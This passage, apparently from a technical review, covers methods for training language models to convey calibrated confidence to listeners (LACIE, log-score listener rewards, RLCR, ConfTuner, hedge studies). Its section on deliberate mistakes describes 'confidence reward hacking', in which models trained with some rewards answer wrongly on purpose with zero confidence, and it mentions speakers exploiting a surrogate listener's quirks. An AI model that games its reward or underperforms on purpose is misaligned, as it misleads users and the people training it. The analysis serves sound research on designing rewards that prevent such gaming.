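| Llama3-8B base | 0.57 / 0.63 / 0.72 | 0.19 / 0.24 / 0.12 | 0.55 / 0.63 / 0.70 | 0.40 / 0.64 / 0.37 |
| Llama3-70B base | 0.53 / 0.65 / 0.80 | 0.27 / 0.21 / 0.14 | 0.58 / 0.78 / 0.84 | 0.30 / 0.35 / 0.40 |
| Mistral-7B chat | 0.63 / 0.57 / 0.79 | 0.23 / 0.21 / 0.09 | 0.52 / 0.51 / 0.67 | 0.58 / 0.48 / 0.50 |
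| Llama3-8B chat | 0.59 / 0.71 / 0.72 | 0.23 / 0.11 / 0.12 | 0.64 / 0.70 / 0.70 | 0.98 / 0.56 / 0.83 |
| Llama3-70B chat | 0.61 / 0.58 / 0.70 | 0.21 / 0.15 / 0.15 | 0.76 / 0.71 / 0.79 | 0.98 / 0.37 / 0.87 |

On the base models, LACIE raised AUROC by an average of 0.207 and lowered ECE by 0.078. Before training, the listener's confidence was hardly related to whether the answer was right, with AUROC between 0.53 and 0.57. Training on correctness alone produced some of this improvement, but LACIE's AUROC was still 0.133 higher on average. On the chat models, LACIE's AUROC was 0.127 higher than without training and 0.117 higher than with correctness training.

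The Llama3-8B chat model is the exception. The two kinds of training nearly tie on AUROC, ECE and precision, but LACIE has higher recall, with the listener accepting 83% of right answers compared with 56% after correctness training. Correctness training evidently taught this model to sound doubtful about its errors, but also about many of its right answers.

An alternative that needs no training is to ask the model to state its confidence as a number. Stengel-Eskin and colleagues tried this without a listener, using the prompt from *Just Ask for Calibration* (Tian, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023). On Mistral-7B, the AUROC of 0.73 was close to LACIE's, but the ECE was 0.36. On Llama3-70B, prompting reached an AUROC of 0.69, an ECE of 0.09, precision of 0.83 and recall of 0.97. The LACIE-trained chat version of that model did better only on AUROC, by 0.01. The LACIE-trained base version had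 an AUROC of 0.80, but its recall was 0.40.

Stengel-Eskin and colleagues point out that the numbers obtained by prompting cluster near 0% and 100%, which can make ECE look good when a model is usually right. That is a fair objection to the ECE figure, but it doesn't explain the precision and recall. These results give little reason to prefer LACIE for a strong chat model whose users are happy to read percentages. The case for LACIE is better with weaker models, and where users won't look at a number, so tone and detail matter.

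The averages also obscure a tradeoff between accepting fewer wrong answers and accepting fewer right ones. For the Mistral-7B base model, training reduced the number of wrong answers the listener accepted from 250 to 109, but it also reduced the number of right answers accepted from 370 to 252. Roughly half of that second drop came from right answers that now sounded too doubtful, as false rejections rose from 115 to 173. The rest came from right answers the speaker no longer gave, largely because it had begun to decline questions. The listener thus accepted about five fewer right answers for every six fewer wrong ones, and whether that is worthwhile depends on how harmful each kind of error is.

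### How the wording changed

Stengel-Eskin and colleagues also labelled 100 examples by hand, without knowing which model had written them. After training, Mistral-7B gave slightly more detail in its right answers than in its wrong ones, whereas the untrained model gave more detail in its wrong answers. The trained model hedged more often on wrong answers, while the untrained one rarely hedged. The trained model also used explicit markers of confidence or doubt more often, such as "100%" and "I'm not too sure".

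The trained model could be blunt when it was right. Asked in which month the attack on Pearl Harbor took place, it answered December, stated 100% confidence, and gave the rationale "Pearl Harbor. Duh." Its confident replies often stressed how easy the question was. Stengel-Eskin and colleagues concede that people may find this rude or annoying. The training did not discourage it, because the listener was instructed to accept answers that sound confident, and contempt for the question makes an answer sound confident.

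Invented backstories also remained after training. LACIE should make them rarer in wrong answers, where they help a falsehood get accepted, but in a right answer a false memory of learning something at school helps the speaker. The same goes for other false details, because only the extracted answer is checked against the key. One question was which US number one single came from Diana Ross's album *Diana*. The untrained model correctly named "Upside Down" but falsely added that two other singles from the album had also reached number one. The reply counted as correct and confident, though a listener who believed it would have picked up two false beliefs along with the true one. The trained model did no better on this question, saying it was not familiar with her work.

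### One listener for training and testing

Mistral-7B judged the training replies, set the threshold, helped choose which version of each speaker to keep, and produced the scores in the results table. A speaker that had only learned which phrases make Mistral-7B accept an answer would do well at every stage. In a small human study, false acceptances fell by 47%, which suggests that the speaker learned more than that.

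When Llama3-8B was the listener in training for the Mistral-7B speaker, AUROC rose from 0.54 to 0.65, about half the gain obtained with Mistral-7B as listener, while ECE fell further than with that listener, to 0.06. The paper doesn't make clear which of the two models scored this speaker. If Mistral-7B did, as it did for the untrained speaker listed beside it, then about half of the improvement in AUROC remains when a different listener scores the speaker.

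A listener probability of 0.66 is the chance that Mistral-7B answers yes when asked whether the phrasing sounds confident. Nobody has fitted these probabilities to how often such answers are right, yet ECE compares them directly with accuracy. AUROC is the safer figure here because it depends only on the ranking.

The threshold also ignores differences in the listener's confidence on either side of it, yet it separates answers at 0.65 and 0.67. If the speaker has a 70% chance of being right, the ideal reply would leave the listener's confidence at 0.7, but no pair in the data ranks that reply above one that leaves it at 0.95, because the listener accepts both. A speaker could therefore satisfy the preference order perfectly while expressing only two levels of confidence, one sure and one doubtful.

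Yeh and colleagues show one way to preserve degrees of confidence. Their system adjusts a reply's distribution of perceived confidence to match observed accuracy, then looks up hedges with a similar distribution in a lexicon. An editing model rewrites the reply using those hedges. This happens after the speaker has written the reply, so it does not train the speaker.

### What each error costs

LACIE ranks accepting a wrong answer as worse than rejecting a right one. Stengel-Eskin and colleagues call this choice conservative and say it may not suit applications where usability matters more than safety.

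Let L_FA be the cost of a false acceptance, meaning the drop in value from (wrong, rejected) to (wrong, accepted), and let L_FR be the cost of a false rejection, the drop from (right, accepted) to (right, rejected). A speaker whose answer has probability p of being right loses (1 − p) · L_FA on average by sounding sure, and p · L_FR by sounding doubtful. Sounding sure is therefore better when

p > L_FA / (L_FA + L_FR)

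If the two errors are equally bad, the cutoff is 0.5. LACIE ranks the two good outcomes equally and puts (wrong, accepted) last, so L_FA must be the larger loss and the cutoff must lie above 0.5. The ranking doesn't determine how far above. If a false acceptance is nine times as bad as a false rejection, as it might be for a question about drug doses, the speaker should sound sure only above 0.9. For someone collecting leads to check later, a false rejection might be four times as bad as a false acceptance, which wastes a check, and the cutoff would be 0.2.

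DPO, however, uses only the ranking of the two replies in a pair, and cutoffs of 0.6 and 0.9 produce the same five kinds of pair. A builder who wants a particular cutoff therefore has to change the proportions of those pairs. The cleanest way is to adjust the number of A-over-B and D-over-C pairs, since each compares two replies with the same correctness and different verdicts. Adding A-over-B pairs should make the speaker bolder, and adding D-over-C pairs should make it more cautious. B-over-C pairs also add caution, so a builder worried about right answers being rejected could drop them. Reversing them would be a mistake, because the speaker would learn to prefer a confident wrong answer to a hesitant right one. DPO gives no formula connecting the proportions to the cutoff, so the builder would have to train several versions and measure where each one starts to sound sure.

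A third option is to let the user set the cutoff. In *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026), the user supplies a target probability with the question, and the model uses it to decide whether to answer or abstain. One trained model can then serve both the patient and the researcher, but the target affects only whether the model answers, not the tone of the answer.

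### Whether deliberate mistakes would pay

LACIE's order creates a further problem by ranking accepted right answers and rejected wrong answers equally at the top. A speaker can get the best outcome every time by deliberately giving a wrong answer and sounding doubtful, whereas a speaker who is 60% sure of an answer and sounds sure gets that outcome only 60% of the time.

Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, call this confidence reward hacking and show that it happens. They trained small models by reinforcement learning to give an answer together with a numerical confidence c. One of their rewards pays 1 for a right answer and subtracts twice the Brier penalty:

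right: 1 − 2(1 − c)²  wrong: −2c²

An honest speaker with probability p of being right reports confidence c = p and expects a reward of p(2p − 1), which is negative when p is below one half. At p = 0.3, for instance, the expected reward for honesty is −0.12, while a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence gets 0. Under the reward that Damani and colleagues used, which has the ordinary Brier penalty, the honest speaker expects p², so trying to answer is always better than being wrong on purpose.

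Tan and colleagues tested these rewards with Qwen2.5-3B on questions from which they had removed some of the source passages. The hard questions were ones the model seldom got right.

| Reward | Accuracy on easy questions | Accuracy on hard questions |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 63% | 21% |
| Correctness minus Brier penalty | 63% | 20% |
| Correctness minus twice the Brier penalty | 53% | 10% |
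| Correctness plus logarithmic score | 20% | 2% |

The relative drop in accuracy was largest on the hard questions, where the rewards most favor giving up. By the end of training, the model sometimes replied "Unknown" with confidence 0. The last two rewards reduced accuracy to almost zero on a set of difficult mathematics problems.

Tan and colleagues prove that, to keep a speaker from making mistakes on purpose, a reward that encourages honest confidence must also be at least as high for a right answer as for a wrong one when confidence is at its lowest. LACIE violates that condition, since it ranks (wrong, rejected) above (right, rejected), but there is little sign that LACIE-trained speakers make deliberate mistakes. On the questions it still answered, the trained Mistral-7B base model was right 60% of the time, compared with 59% before training. This is probably because of DPO, which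 uses pairs of replies in which the model was trying to answer and penalises straying far from the starting model. Using LACIE's ranking as a reward in reinforcement learning would give much less protection, because the speaker keeps generating new replies and learns from whatever scores well.

The repair is simple. Rank the outcomes

(right, accepted) > (right, rejected) = (wrong, rejected) > (wrong, accepted)

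and a deliberate error never beats an honest attempt. In the Australian example, D over B disappears and A over D takes its place, so there are still five kinds of pair. The cutoff for sounding sure still depends only on L_FA and L_FR, and the builder can still set it anywhere. Nobody appears to have trained a speaker on this order.

*Think Through Uncertainty* (2026) avoids the problem in another way. The two responses in each of its DPO pairs make the same claims and differ only in stated confidence, which one response corrects wherever it didn't fit the facts. Training on these pairs can teach a model how confident to be in an answer, but not which answer to give. The method has no listener, but one could be added by having a model rewrite a reply to sound more or less confident without changing the answer. This would produce pairs like A over B and D over C with everything else held fixed.

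### Attempts on newer models

The models in the original experiments date from 2023 and 2024. As of December 2026, there seems to be no published study that trains a 2025 or 2026 model with LACIE and then measures a listener's confidence. The closest to a replication is in *ConfTuner*, where Li, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained three slightly newer models with LACIE as a baseline for their own method. They trained on HotpotQA questions and scored the models' stated confidence, without a listener.

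ConfTuner has the model state a confidence from 0% to 100% after its answer. It then applies the Brier penalty to every number the model could have stated, weighted by the probability of stating it:

Σᵢ qᵢ · (y − i/100)²

Here qᵢ is the probability that the model states i%, and y is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The table shows results averaged over five sets of questions for the untrained model, LACIE and ConfTuner, in that order. For the last column, the models stated their confidence as high, medium or low.

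| Model | ECE, percentages | AUROC, percentages | AUROC, high/medium/low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.28 / 0.24 / 0.11 | 0.59 / 0.62 / 0.67 | 0.57 / 0.51 / 0.65 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.38 / 0.34 / 0.29 | 0.62 / 0.65 / 0.69 | 0.55 / 0.53 / 0.63 |
| Ministral-8B | 0.44 / 0.37 / 0.19 | 0.52 / 0.58 / 0.68 | 0.52 / 0.53 / 0.66 |

LACIE helped a little with percentages, but with verbal labels it made results worse on two of the three models. Accuracy on TriviaQA also fell from 74% to 54% for Llama-3.1-8B, though it hardly changed for Qwen2.5-7B. Declined answers may account for part of the fall.

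These figures are weak evidence against LACIE, since Li and colleagues were testing a rival method and measured something LACIE does not train. A speaker can give its listener the right impression through tone and detail even if the confidence it states at the end stays at 90%. Li and colleagues also criticise LACIE for relying on a model's inaccurate judgement of which replies sound confident. LACIE uses that judgement to simulate a listener's reaction, so what matters is whether people react in the same way. The inaccuracy would be a serious fault if LACIE used the judgement to measure the speaker's own certainty.

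In another experiment, Li and colleagues asked the ConfTuner-trained Llama model to express its uncertainty in words, and had GPT-4o estimate how confident each reply sounded. Compared with the untrained model, AUROC rose from 0.62 to 0.68 and ECE fell from 0.19 to 0.15. Training on numbers alone thus improved the confidence estimates that a separate listener drew from the wording, and it needed only 2,000 replies, compared with 100,000 for LACIE. They did not test LACIE this way, so it is not known which method leaves such a listener better informed.

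Other researchers have carried the listener over to different tasks. Gambashidze, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Listener-Rewarded Thinking in VLMs for Image Preferences*, trained a model to predict which of two images people would prefer. A frozen copy of the original model reads the reasoning without the final answer and gives a probability p to the correct image. The speaker earns half a point for choosing correctly and up to a quarter of a point more from the listener:

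0.5 · (1 if correct, otherwise 0) + 0.5 · max(0, p − 0.5)

The reward also includes a point for correct formatting. Above 0.5, it varies with the listener's confidence, whereas LACIE's threshold discards those differences. On images from newer generators than those in the training data, accuracy was 76% with the listener and 72% without it. But the reward does not train calibration, because it is for persuading the listener of the truth and never favours sounding doubtful.

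*Balancing Faithfulness and Performance in Reasoning via Multi-Listener Soft Execution* (Sivakumaran, Yu and colleagues, 2026), which shares two of LACIE's three authors, rewards a speaker model when other models can continue its unfinished reasoning and reach the same answer. On Qwen3-14B, this made the speaker more likely to mention that a hint had changed its answer, but lowered accuracy by an average of 3.2 points. Adding a reward for correctness to the same training worked poorly. Training for the listeners first and for correctness afterwards worked better. LACIE's pairs mix the two aims throughout, and the D over B pairs put them in direct conflict, so separating them might help there too.

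*Calibrating LLM Explanations to Human Decisions with Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes the listener more realistic by replacing the prompt with small networks fitted to about 21,000 decisions that people made after reading a model's explanations. The networks predict how people's decisions will divide on a new case and its explanation, and reinforcement learning uses this prediction as its reward. People disagree so much that correctly predicting the majority's choice every time would match only 72.9% of individual decisions. A predicted probability preserves this disagreement, which a single verdict of accept or reject would hide.

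## Scoring the probabilities a listener forms after reading

LACIE reduces the listener's reaction to accepting or rejecting one short answer. Band and colleagues keep the listener's probabilities and evaluate whole paragraphs, which have no single answer to accept or reject. A short biography, for example, may make a dozen claims, and different readers will later need different ones. Band and colleagues therefore judge a paragraph by how well someone who has read it can forecast the answer to a related question.

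### Calibration as a property of the listener's forecasts

A user sends the speaker an open request q, such as a request for a clinical note, and the speaker writes a text z. Later a listener faces a question x, such as which illness the patient has, whose true answer is y. The listener's forecast f(x, z) gives a probability to every possible answer. The speaker is calibrated with respect to that listener if, for every forecast p and every answer y,

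P(the true answer is y | f(x, z) = p) = p_y

Calibration requires that, among all the cases in which the note leads the doctor to give 70% to pneumonia, 20% to bronchitis and 10% to asthma, the three illnesses occur in those proportions. A weaker version, *confidence calibration*, considers only the answer the listener thinks most likely, which should be right 70% of the time when the listener gives it a probability of 0.7. ECE measures departures from this weaker version.

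For the reward, Band and colleagues use the logarithmic score, which is the logarithm of the probability that the listener gives to the true answer:

R = log f(x, z)_y

Suppose the listener is choosing between two answers, and the first is right in 60% of cases like this one. If the text leaves the listener at 0.9 for the first answer, the reward is log 0.9 = −0.105 when that answer is right and log 0.1 = −2.303 when it is wrong. The average is

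0.6 × (−0.105) + 0.4 × (−2.303) ≈ −0.98

A text that leaves the listener with a probability of 0.6 scores 0.6 × log 0.6 + 0.4 × log 0.4, or about −0.67. The table repeats the calculation for other probabilities and shows the decision that LACIE's cutoff of 0.66 would give for each.

| Listener's probability for the first answer | Average reward if it is right 60% of the time | Average reward if it is right 90% of the time | Verdict at a cutoff of 0.66 |
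|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −0.69 | −0.69 | rejected |
| 0.6 | −0.67 | −0.55 | rejected |
| 0.7 | −0.70 | −0.44 | accepted |
| 0.8 | −0.78 | −0.36 | accepted |
| 0.9 | −0.98 | −0.33 | accepted |
| 0.99 | −1.85 | −0.47 | accepted |

Accept-or-reject training treats the last four rows alike. The log score distinguishes them, and the listener probability that scores best rises from 0.6 to 0.9 as the answer becomes more reliable. Nobody has to know in advance that an answer has a 60% chance of being right. Each training question supplies one outcome, right or wrong, and averaging over many similar questions moves the speaker towards wording that leaves the listener with a probability near 0.6.

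### Doubt has to go to a named answer

Open questions have more than two possible answers, which changes what the reward encourages. The simulated listener assigns zero probability to any answer that is not in the text. Band and colleagues replace that zero with 0.0001 to keep the logarithm finite, so a text that omits the true answer receives a reward of −9.2.

A speaker who is 60% sure of one answer and can think of no other earns the highest expected reward by claiming certainty. If the answer is wrong, the reward is −9.2 however much the speaker hedged, and if it is right, hedging only lowers the reward. If the speaker can name a second candidate with a 10% chance of being right, and the remaining 30% lies with answers it cannot name, the text with the highest expected reward leads the listener to divide all the probability between the two named answers in the ratio 6 to 1. The listener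 then assigns a probability of 0.86 to an answer that is right 60% of the time.

The proof that honesty maximises the reward assumes that the speaker can spread probability over every possible answer. This is nearly true for a trivia question with two or three plausible answers, but much less so for an obscure one. The reward does avoid a danger in LACIE's ranking, because it gives the speaker no reason to make deliberate mistakes. Expressing doubt about a wrong answer does not increase the reward unless it raises the listener's probability for the true answer.

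One example asks what Hiram Percy Maxim invented for guns. The correct answer is the silencer. A model trained only for factual accuracy named the Maxim machine gun and expressed no doubt. The calibrated speaker gave 50% to the Maxim gun, 25% to the silencer and 25% to the machine gun. Both texts rank a wrong answer first, so a grader who looks only at the top answer would score them equally. Under the log score, the calibrated text gets −1.39 if the listener takes it literally, while the other gets −9.2. The example also shows that the lists can be crude, because the Maxim gun is a machine gun and the speaker counted it as two separate answers.

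### What calibrated forecasts do for decisions

Suppose a doctor's loss is 1 for a wrong diagnosis, 0 for a right one, and 0.3 for sending the patient for more tests. A doctor who takes the forecast at face value should name the illness when its probability is above 0.7 and order tests otherwise. Band and colleagues extend an earlier theorem about forecasts to show that, if the forecasts are confidence calibrated, no other cutoff would give a lower average loss with the same forecasts. They also prove that the doctor can then calculate the average loss from these decisions before learning any of the outcomes.

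The proof for confidence calibration covers only choices of this form, in which every wrong answer is equally bad. If mistaking a heart attack for indigestion is far worse than the reverse, the doctor needs the whole distribution to be calibrated, which Band and colleagues call very difficult to achieve in practice.

Calibrated forecasts can still be uninformative. If the speaker always leads the listener to a probability equal to the average accuracy, the doctor's decisions will be the best possible given almost no information. The guarantees also assume exact calibration and are averages over one population of questions, so they don't extend to a clinic if the speaker was trained on trivia.

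### First stage: learning to state doubt

Reinforcement learning can only strengthen sentences that the speaker already sometimes produces. Band and colleagues therefore first teach Llama 2 7B to express confidence at all, in a step they call summary distillation.

A language model turns each question taken from TriviaQA into a request for a paragraph. One request is about the novel whose young hero hides in an apple barrel at sea. For each of 10,000 requests, Llama writes eight paragraphs. Claude 2 then merges the eight into one summary, with statements of confidence that reflect how often each claim appeared. If seven paragraphs name one book and the eighth names another, the summary might give the first book a confidence of about 90%. Llama is then fine-tuned on the summaries so that it learns to write such a paragraph in one attempt.

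At this point the stated confidence reflects only how consistent the model's answers are. A model that makes the same mistake eight times out of eight will learn to state it with certainty. The second stage supplies the answer key needed to correct this.

### Second stage: reinforcement learning with a surrogate listener

The second stage ran for 1,500 steps with 512 paragraphs per step, so a listener had to read about 768,000 paragraphs. To avoid paying for Claude to read them all, Band and colleagues trained two smaller networks to imitate Claude's forecasts on 20,000 questions. They had instructed Claude to ignore any prior knowledge of the answers when making those forecasts.

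The first network, with 3 billion parameters, reads the question and the paragraph and lists every candidate answer. The second, with 7 billion, reads the same material plus one candidate and returns a probability for it. On the apple-barrel question, the trained speaker gave 75% to *Treasure Island*, 15% to *The Wonderful Wizard of Oz*, 5% to *The Adventures of Tom Sawyer* and 5% to some other book. With a text like this, the networks only have to copy out the list, which is why Band and colleagues thought small ones would be adequate.

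The speaker is then trained to maximise

log f̃(x, z)_y − λ · |1 − Σ f̃(x, z)_y′| − β · log(π(z | q) / π₀(z | q))

Here f̃ is the surrogate's forecast, the sum runs over all answers y′, π is the speaker in training, and π₀ is the speaker as it stood after summary distillation. Band and colleagues set λ to 5 and β to 0.1.

The middle term keeps the probabilities adding up to 1. The second network scores each candidate separately, so it could otherwise give 0.95 to three rival answers at once. Without the penalty, a text that produced those scores would earn almost the full reward whichever of the three was true. Because the scores add up to 2.85, the penalty subtracts 5 × 1.85, or 9.25. The proof that honesty remains optimal requires λ to be greater than 1. Multiplying probabilities that add up to 1 by a factor Z greater than 1 adds log Z to the reward but incurs a penalty of λ(Z − 1), which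 is larger because log Z never exceeds Z − 1.

The last term is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) penalty, which penalizes the speaker for moving away from its starting point. The surrogate was trained on paragraphs like those the speaker wrote after the first stage, and its forecasts may be wrong for very different text. Without the penalty, the speaker could drift towards odd phrasings that the surrogate scores highly but no other reader would understand. Band and colleagues also add a constant of 5 to every reward and found that this reduced such exploitation.

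### Simulated results

Band and colleagues mainly compare their model with a second Llama 2 7B, which they trained by reinforcement learning on the same questions and rewarded for including the correct answer. Claude was the listener in all the question-answering tests. Jeopardy contains quiz questions, SciQ science exam questions, and BioASQ biomedical questions written by experts. Each cell gives accuracy, then ECE.

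| Test | Trained for factual accuracy | Summary distillation only | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 63.3% / 0.367 | 61.0% / 0.166 | 64.7% / 0.108 |
| Jeopardy | 64.1% / 0.359 | 62.5% / 0.162 | 65.7% / 0.088 |
| SciQ | 56.1% / 0.439 | 54.9% / 0.313 | 56.9% / 0.213 |
| BioASQ | 38.0% / 0.620 | 38.5% / 0.389 | 38.9% / 0.342 |
| Biographies | 39.9% / 0.601 | 44.5% / 0.301 | 46.8% / 0.266 |

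The large gap between the first and last columns shows little more than that a speaker who expresses some doubt does better than one who expresses none. Band and colleagues set the listener's confidence in the factuality-trained model to 1 instead of measuring it, because that model's answers express no doubt. Its ECE is therefore the share of answers it gets wrong.

The last two columns isolate the effect of the listener-based reward, which lowered ECE by between 0.04 and 0.10 and raised accuracy by up to 3.8 percentage points. On TriviaQA, the trained speaker also matched the procedure it had learned from, which samples eight paragraphs and has Claude summarise them for every new question. That procedure had an ECE of 0.112. GPT-4, when asked to attach probabilities to its claims, was far more accurate, at 77.7%, but had an ECE of 0.212.

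ECE can be low even when a speaker's confidence does not distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones. A speaker that attached "65%" to every answer, roughly its accuracy on TriviaQA, would have an ECE near zero on TriviaQA, about 0.01 on Jeopardy, 0.08 on SciQ and 0.26 on BioASQ, lower than the trained speaker's on all four. Band and colleagues recognise this problem and plot accuracy against confidence, which shows that the trained speaker uses a wide range of confidence levels and that its more confident answers are more often right. They do not report AUROC, so we cannot tell how well the listener could separate right answers from wrong ones, or compare the speaker with LACIE on that point.

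The biographies are the hardest test, because the speaker never trained on them and nothing in the request indicates what the listener will want to know. Claude split 500 biographies into separate claims, discarded matters of opinion, and checked the rest against Wikipedia. Part of the gain in accuracy comes from vagueness, since Band and colleagues found that their speakers made more claims that were correct but imprecise. The biography of the racing-car designer Rory Byrne has hedged claims about which teams he worked for and ends with a fully confident claim that he had a profound impact on Formula 1.

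Claude also supplied the forecasts that the surrogate learned to imitate, so the simulated tests use the same judge as the training. When people read the TriviaQA paragraphs, ECE was 0.116, close to the 0.108 measured when Claude read them.

### Scoring the number the speaker states

Much of this machinery is unnecessary if the speaker states a number and the reward scores that number directly. In *Rewarding Doubt*, Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues (2025) had Llama-3-8B answer trivia questions and then give its confidence as a whole number from 0 to 10. They divided this number by 10 to get a probability q and graded it with the logarithmic score, keeping q above 0 and below 1 to avoid taking the logarithm of zero.

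On TriviaQA, ECE fell from 0.346 to 0.023 and AUROC rose from 0.59 to 0.86, while accuracy stayed at 63%. Bani-Harouni and colleagues compare these results with LACIE's published ECE of 0.12 and AUROC of 0.72, but LACIE's figures are based on how a listener reacted to the phrasing, whereas their own are based on a numerical confidence that needed no interpretation.

The improvement partly carried over to other subjects. On MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, training reduced ECE from 0.45 to 0.11. On CommonsenseQA, ECE did not improve (0.28 before training, 0.29 after), but AUROC rose from 0.54 to 0.64.

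Accuracy held steady because Bani-Harouni and colleagues treat the answer as fixed and train only the confidence that follows it. When Tan and colleagues let training change the answers too, with the log score as the only reward, accuracy fell below 0.1% on all four of their datasets. A model can always get a nearly perfect log score by giving an absurd answer with confidence near zero. Band and colleagues avoid this risk by applying the same logarithm to the probability of the true answer instead of the probability that the stated answer is right.

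Damani and colleagues train the answer and the confidence together. Their method, RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards), pays 1 for a right answer and subtracts the Brier penalty:

right: 1 − (1 − q)²  wrong: −q²

They prove that the best policy is to give the answer most likely to be right and state its true probability. The proof holds for any proper scoring rule with a bounded penalty, provided the reward for a correct answer is large enough to outweigh that penalty. It does not cover the log score, whose penalty is unbounded.

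On HotpotQA, RLCR reached an accuracy of 62.1%, an AUROC of 0.69 and an ECE of 0.03. Accuracy was almost as high as with a reward for correctness alone, and ECE was less than a tenth as high. On six other tests, the average ECE was 0.21 with RLCR and 0.46 with the correctness reward. Damani and colleagues concede that the error often remains high on unfamiliar tasks. The model writes an analysis of its uncertainty before stating its confidence. Telling the trained model to leave out the analysis cut its output from 249 tokens to 113 and raised ECE on HotpotQA to 0.09, so most of the benefit comes from the reward.

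### A reward as a crowd of users

Tan and colleagues show that rewards like RLCR's have a simple interpretation in terms of users with different standards. Imagine a user who acts on an answer only if its stated confidence exceeds a threshold t. Acting on a right answer gains 1, acting on a wrong one loses t/(1 − t), and doing nothing scores 0. With those stakes, acting breaks even when the chance of being right is exactly t. Now let w(t) be the weight given to users with threshold t, and add up the gains and losses of everyone who acts when the speaker states confidence c:

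right: ∫₀ᶜ w(t) dt  wrong: −∫₀ᶜ w(t) · t/(1 − t) dt

Setting w(t) = 2(1 − t) gives 2c − c², or 1 − (1 − c)², for a right answer and −c² for a wrong one, which is exactly RLCR's reward. A crowd of users with many thresholds produces a graded reward, while a single user with one threshold would produce a reward with two levels, much like accept or reject.

A builder can also use the weights to choose which way the speaker should err. RLCR gives more weight to bold users with low thresholds, and its penalty is symmetrical. If the true chance of being right is 0.6, stating either 0.8 or 0.4 lowers the expected score by 0.04. Weighting all thresholds equally gives a score of c for a right answer and c + log(1 − c) for a wrong one. Stating 0.8 then lowers the expected score by 0.077 and stating 0.4 lowers it by 0.038, so overstating the chance is penalised about twice as much as understating it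 by the same amount.

Tan and colleagues trained small models with a range of such rewards and found that, with one exception, the models became less overconfident as the weights shifted towards cautious users. Such rewards can also lower accuracy. On the easier problems in DeepMath-103K, a set of difficult mathematics questions, Qwen2.5-3B scored 33% with the equal-weight reward and 53% with a reward for correctness alone. In theory, neither reward gives a speaker an incentive to fail, so the optimisation may have gone badly.

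### What a stated number leaves out

These methods need only an answer key. There is no simulated listener to build or run, or whose quirks the speaker could exploit. Software can also use the stated confidence. Damani and colleagues sampled several answers to each question, weighted each answer's vote by its stated confidence, and got higher accuracy than with an ordinary majority vote.

None of the three studies had people read the answers. Someone who reads a page of fluent reasoning followed by "confidence: 0.6" may end up with a confidence of 0.8, and Steyvers and colleagues' finding about long explanations suggests that many people would. The rewards also score one confidence number per answer, so they do not cover a paragraph that makes a dozen claims. Damani and colleagues also found that, outside HotpotQA, the confidences of rival answers sampled for the same question often added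 up to more than 1. Band and colleagues' normalisation term penalises this inconsistency within a single text.

A stated number is probably better for a quiz program that displays one answer and a percentage. The argument for using a listener applies to longer texts and to users who respond to the prose.

### One hedge, many readings

Another advantage of percentages over words is that their meaning is more stable. *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* (Liu and Cohan, 2026) tested 13 models on 11 datasets to see whether each hedge a model uses has a fixed relationship to its internal confidence. It estimated that confidence by checking how often the model's other answers to the same question contradicted the hedged sentence. Within one dataset, the average confidence behind a hedge predicted the confidence of new sentences containing it with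 an error of 0.08 to 0.16. Across datasets, the error rose to between 0.12 and 0.29.

The models kept their hedges in a similar order from task to task, but much of that consistency came from the difference between hedged and unhedged sentences. For Qwen3-32B, the rank correlation between datasets was 0.88 with unhedged sentences included and 0.27 without them. A listener therefore cannot learn a single probability for a model's "perhaps" that holds across tasks, unless training has first made the model use the word consistently.

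Listeners also differ in how they read the same hedge. Band and colleagues' test on biographies converts hedges with a short table that gives each phrase one probability, such as 0.75 for "likely" and 0.3 for "possible", and Claude extends the table to other phrases. Yeh and colleagues instead represent the reading of a hedged statement as a Beta distribution, which covers the numbers from 0 to 1 and can take many shapes. Its two parameters, a and b, determine the average reading, a/(a + b), and the *concentration*, a + b, which is high when readers agree.

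Disagreement among readers has a cost that a reward based on one reading will miss. Suppose an answer has probability p of being right, and readers of the hedge arrive at different values of q, with average m and variance v. The expected Brier penalty is

(m − p)² + v + p(1 − p)

The first term measures the average reader's miscalibration, and the second penalizes ambiguity. A simulated listener that returns only the average reading sets v to zero, so "60%" and a vague hedge with an average reading of 0.6 receive the same score.

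With the log score, disagreement among readers can lower the reward substantially. If the answer is right 60% of the time and every reader gives it a probability of 0.6, the average reward is −0.67. If readers' probabilities average 0.6 with a concentration of 10, the reward drops to −0.73. With a concentration of 2, where readers hardly agree at all, it is −0.98, the same as for a phrase that leaves every reader at 0.9.

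A builder can account for this by sampling several listeners' readings of each text and averaging their scores instead of their probabilities. The speaker would then score higher for using phrases that everyone understands alike. Assuming a single reading probably does little harm to Band and colleagues' speaker, because most of its statements of confidence are percentages, but it would matter much more for a speaker trained to sound natural. Averaging cannot make one text calibrated for readers who interpret it differently. If half the readers take "likely" as 0.5 and half as 0.7, answers called "likely" that are right 60% of the time are miscalibrated for both halves.

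Yeh and colleagues propose a different measure, Faithfulness Divergence. It asks how far the distribution of readings would shift if one updated it on the outcome, and multiplies the shift by the concentration:

FD = (a + b) · KL(updated distribution ‖ original distribution)

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures the difference between two distributions. In their data, confident wrong answers scored 2.93 when readers agreed on them and 0.49 when readers disagreed. They use the score to measure how strongly a text misled its audience, and the ordering makes sense for that, but the score would make a poor reward. In the example above, where the average reading is exactly right at 0.6, the expected divergence falls from 0.47 to 0.38 when the concentration drops from 10 to 2, so a speaker trained to minimise it could gain by choosing vaguer words.

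Yeh and colleagues' rewriting system looks up hedges to match a target distribution. When it took its confidence from the agreement among 20 sampled answers, it reduced a version of expected calibration error (ECE) adapted to distributions by 45% to 59% across three tests. Giving the rewriting model the target distribution without the lookup worked less well, so a measured vocabulary of hedges seems useful. The measurements came from three small language models, each of which rated every statement three times. Yeh and colleagues checked these ratings against human annotations, but nine ratings from three models may not vary the way people's ratings do, and the concentration is the quantity most likely to be inaccurate as a result. A builder who wants to penalize a speaker for ambiguity would need to measure concentration on human readers.

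## Rewarding what the listener believes or experiences afterwards

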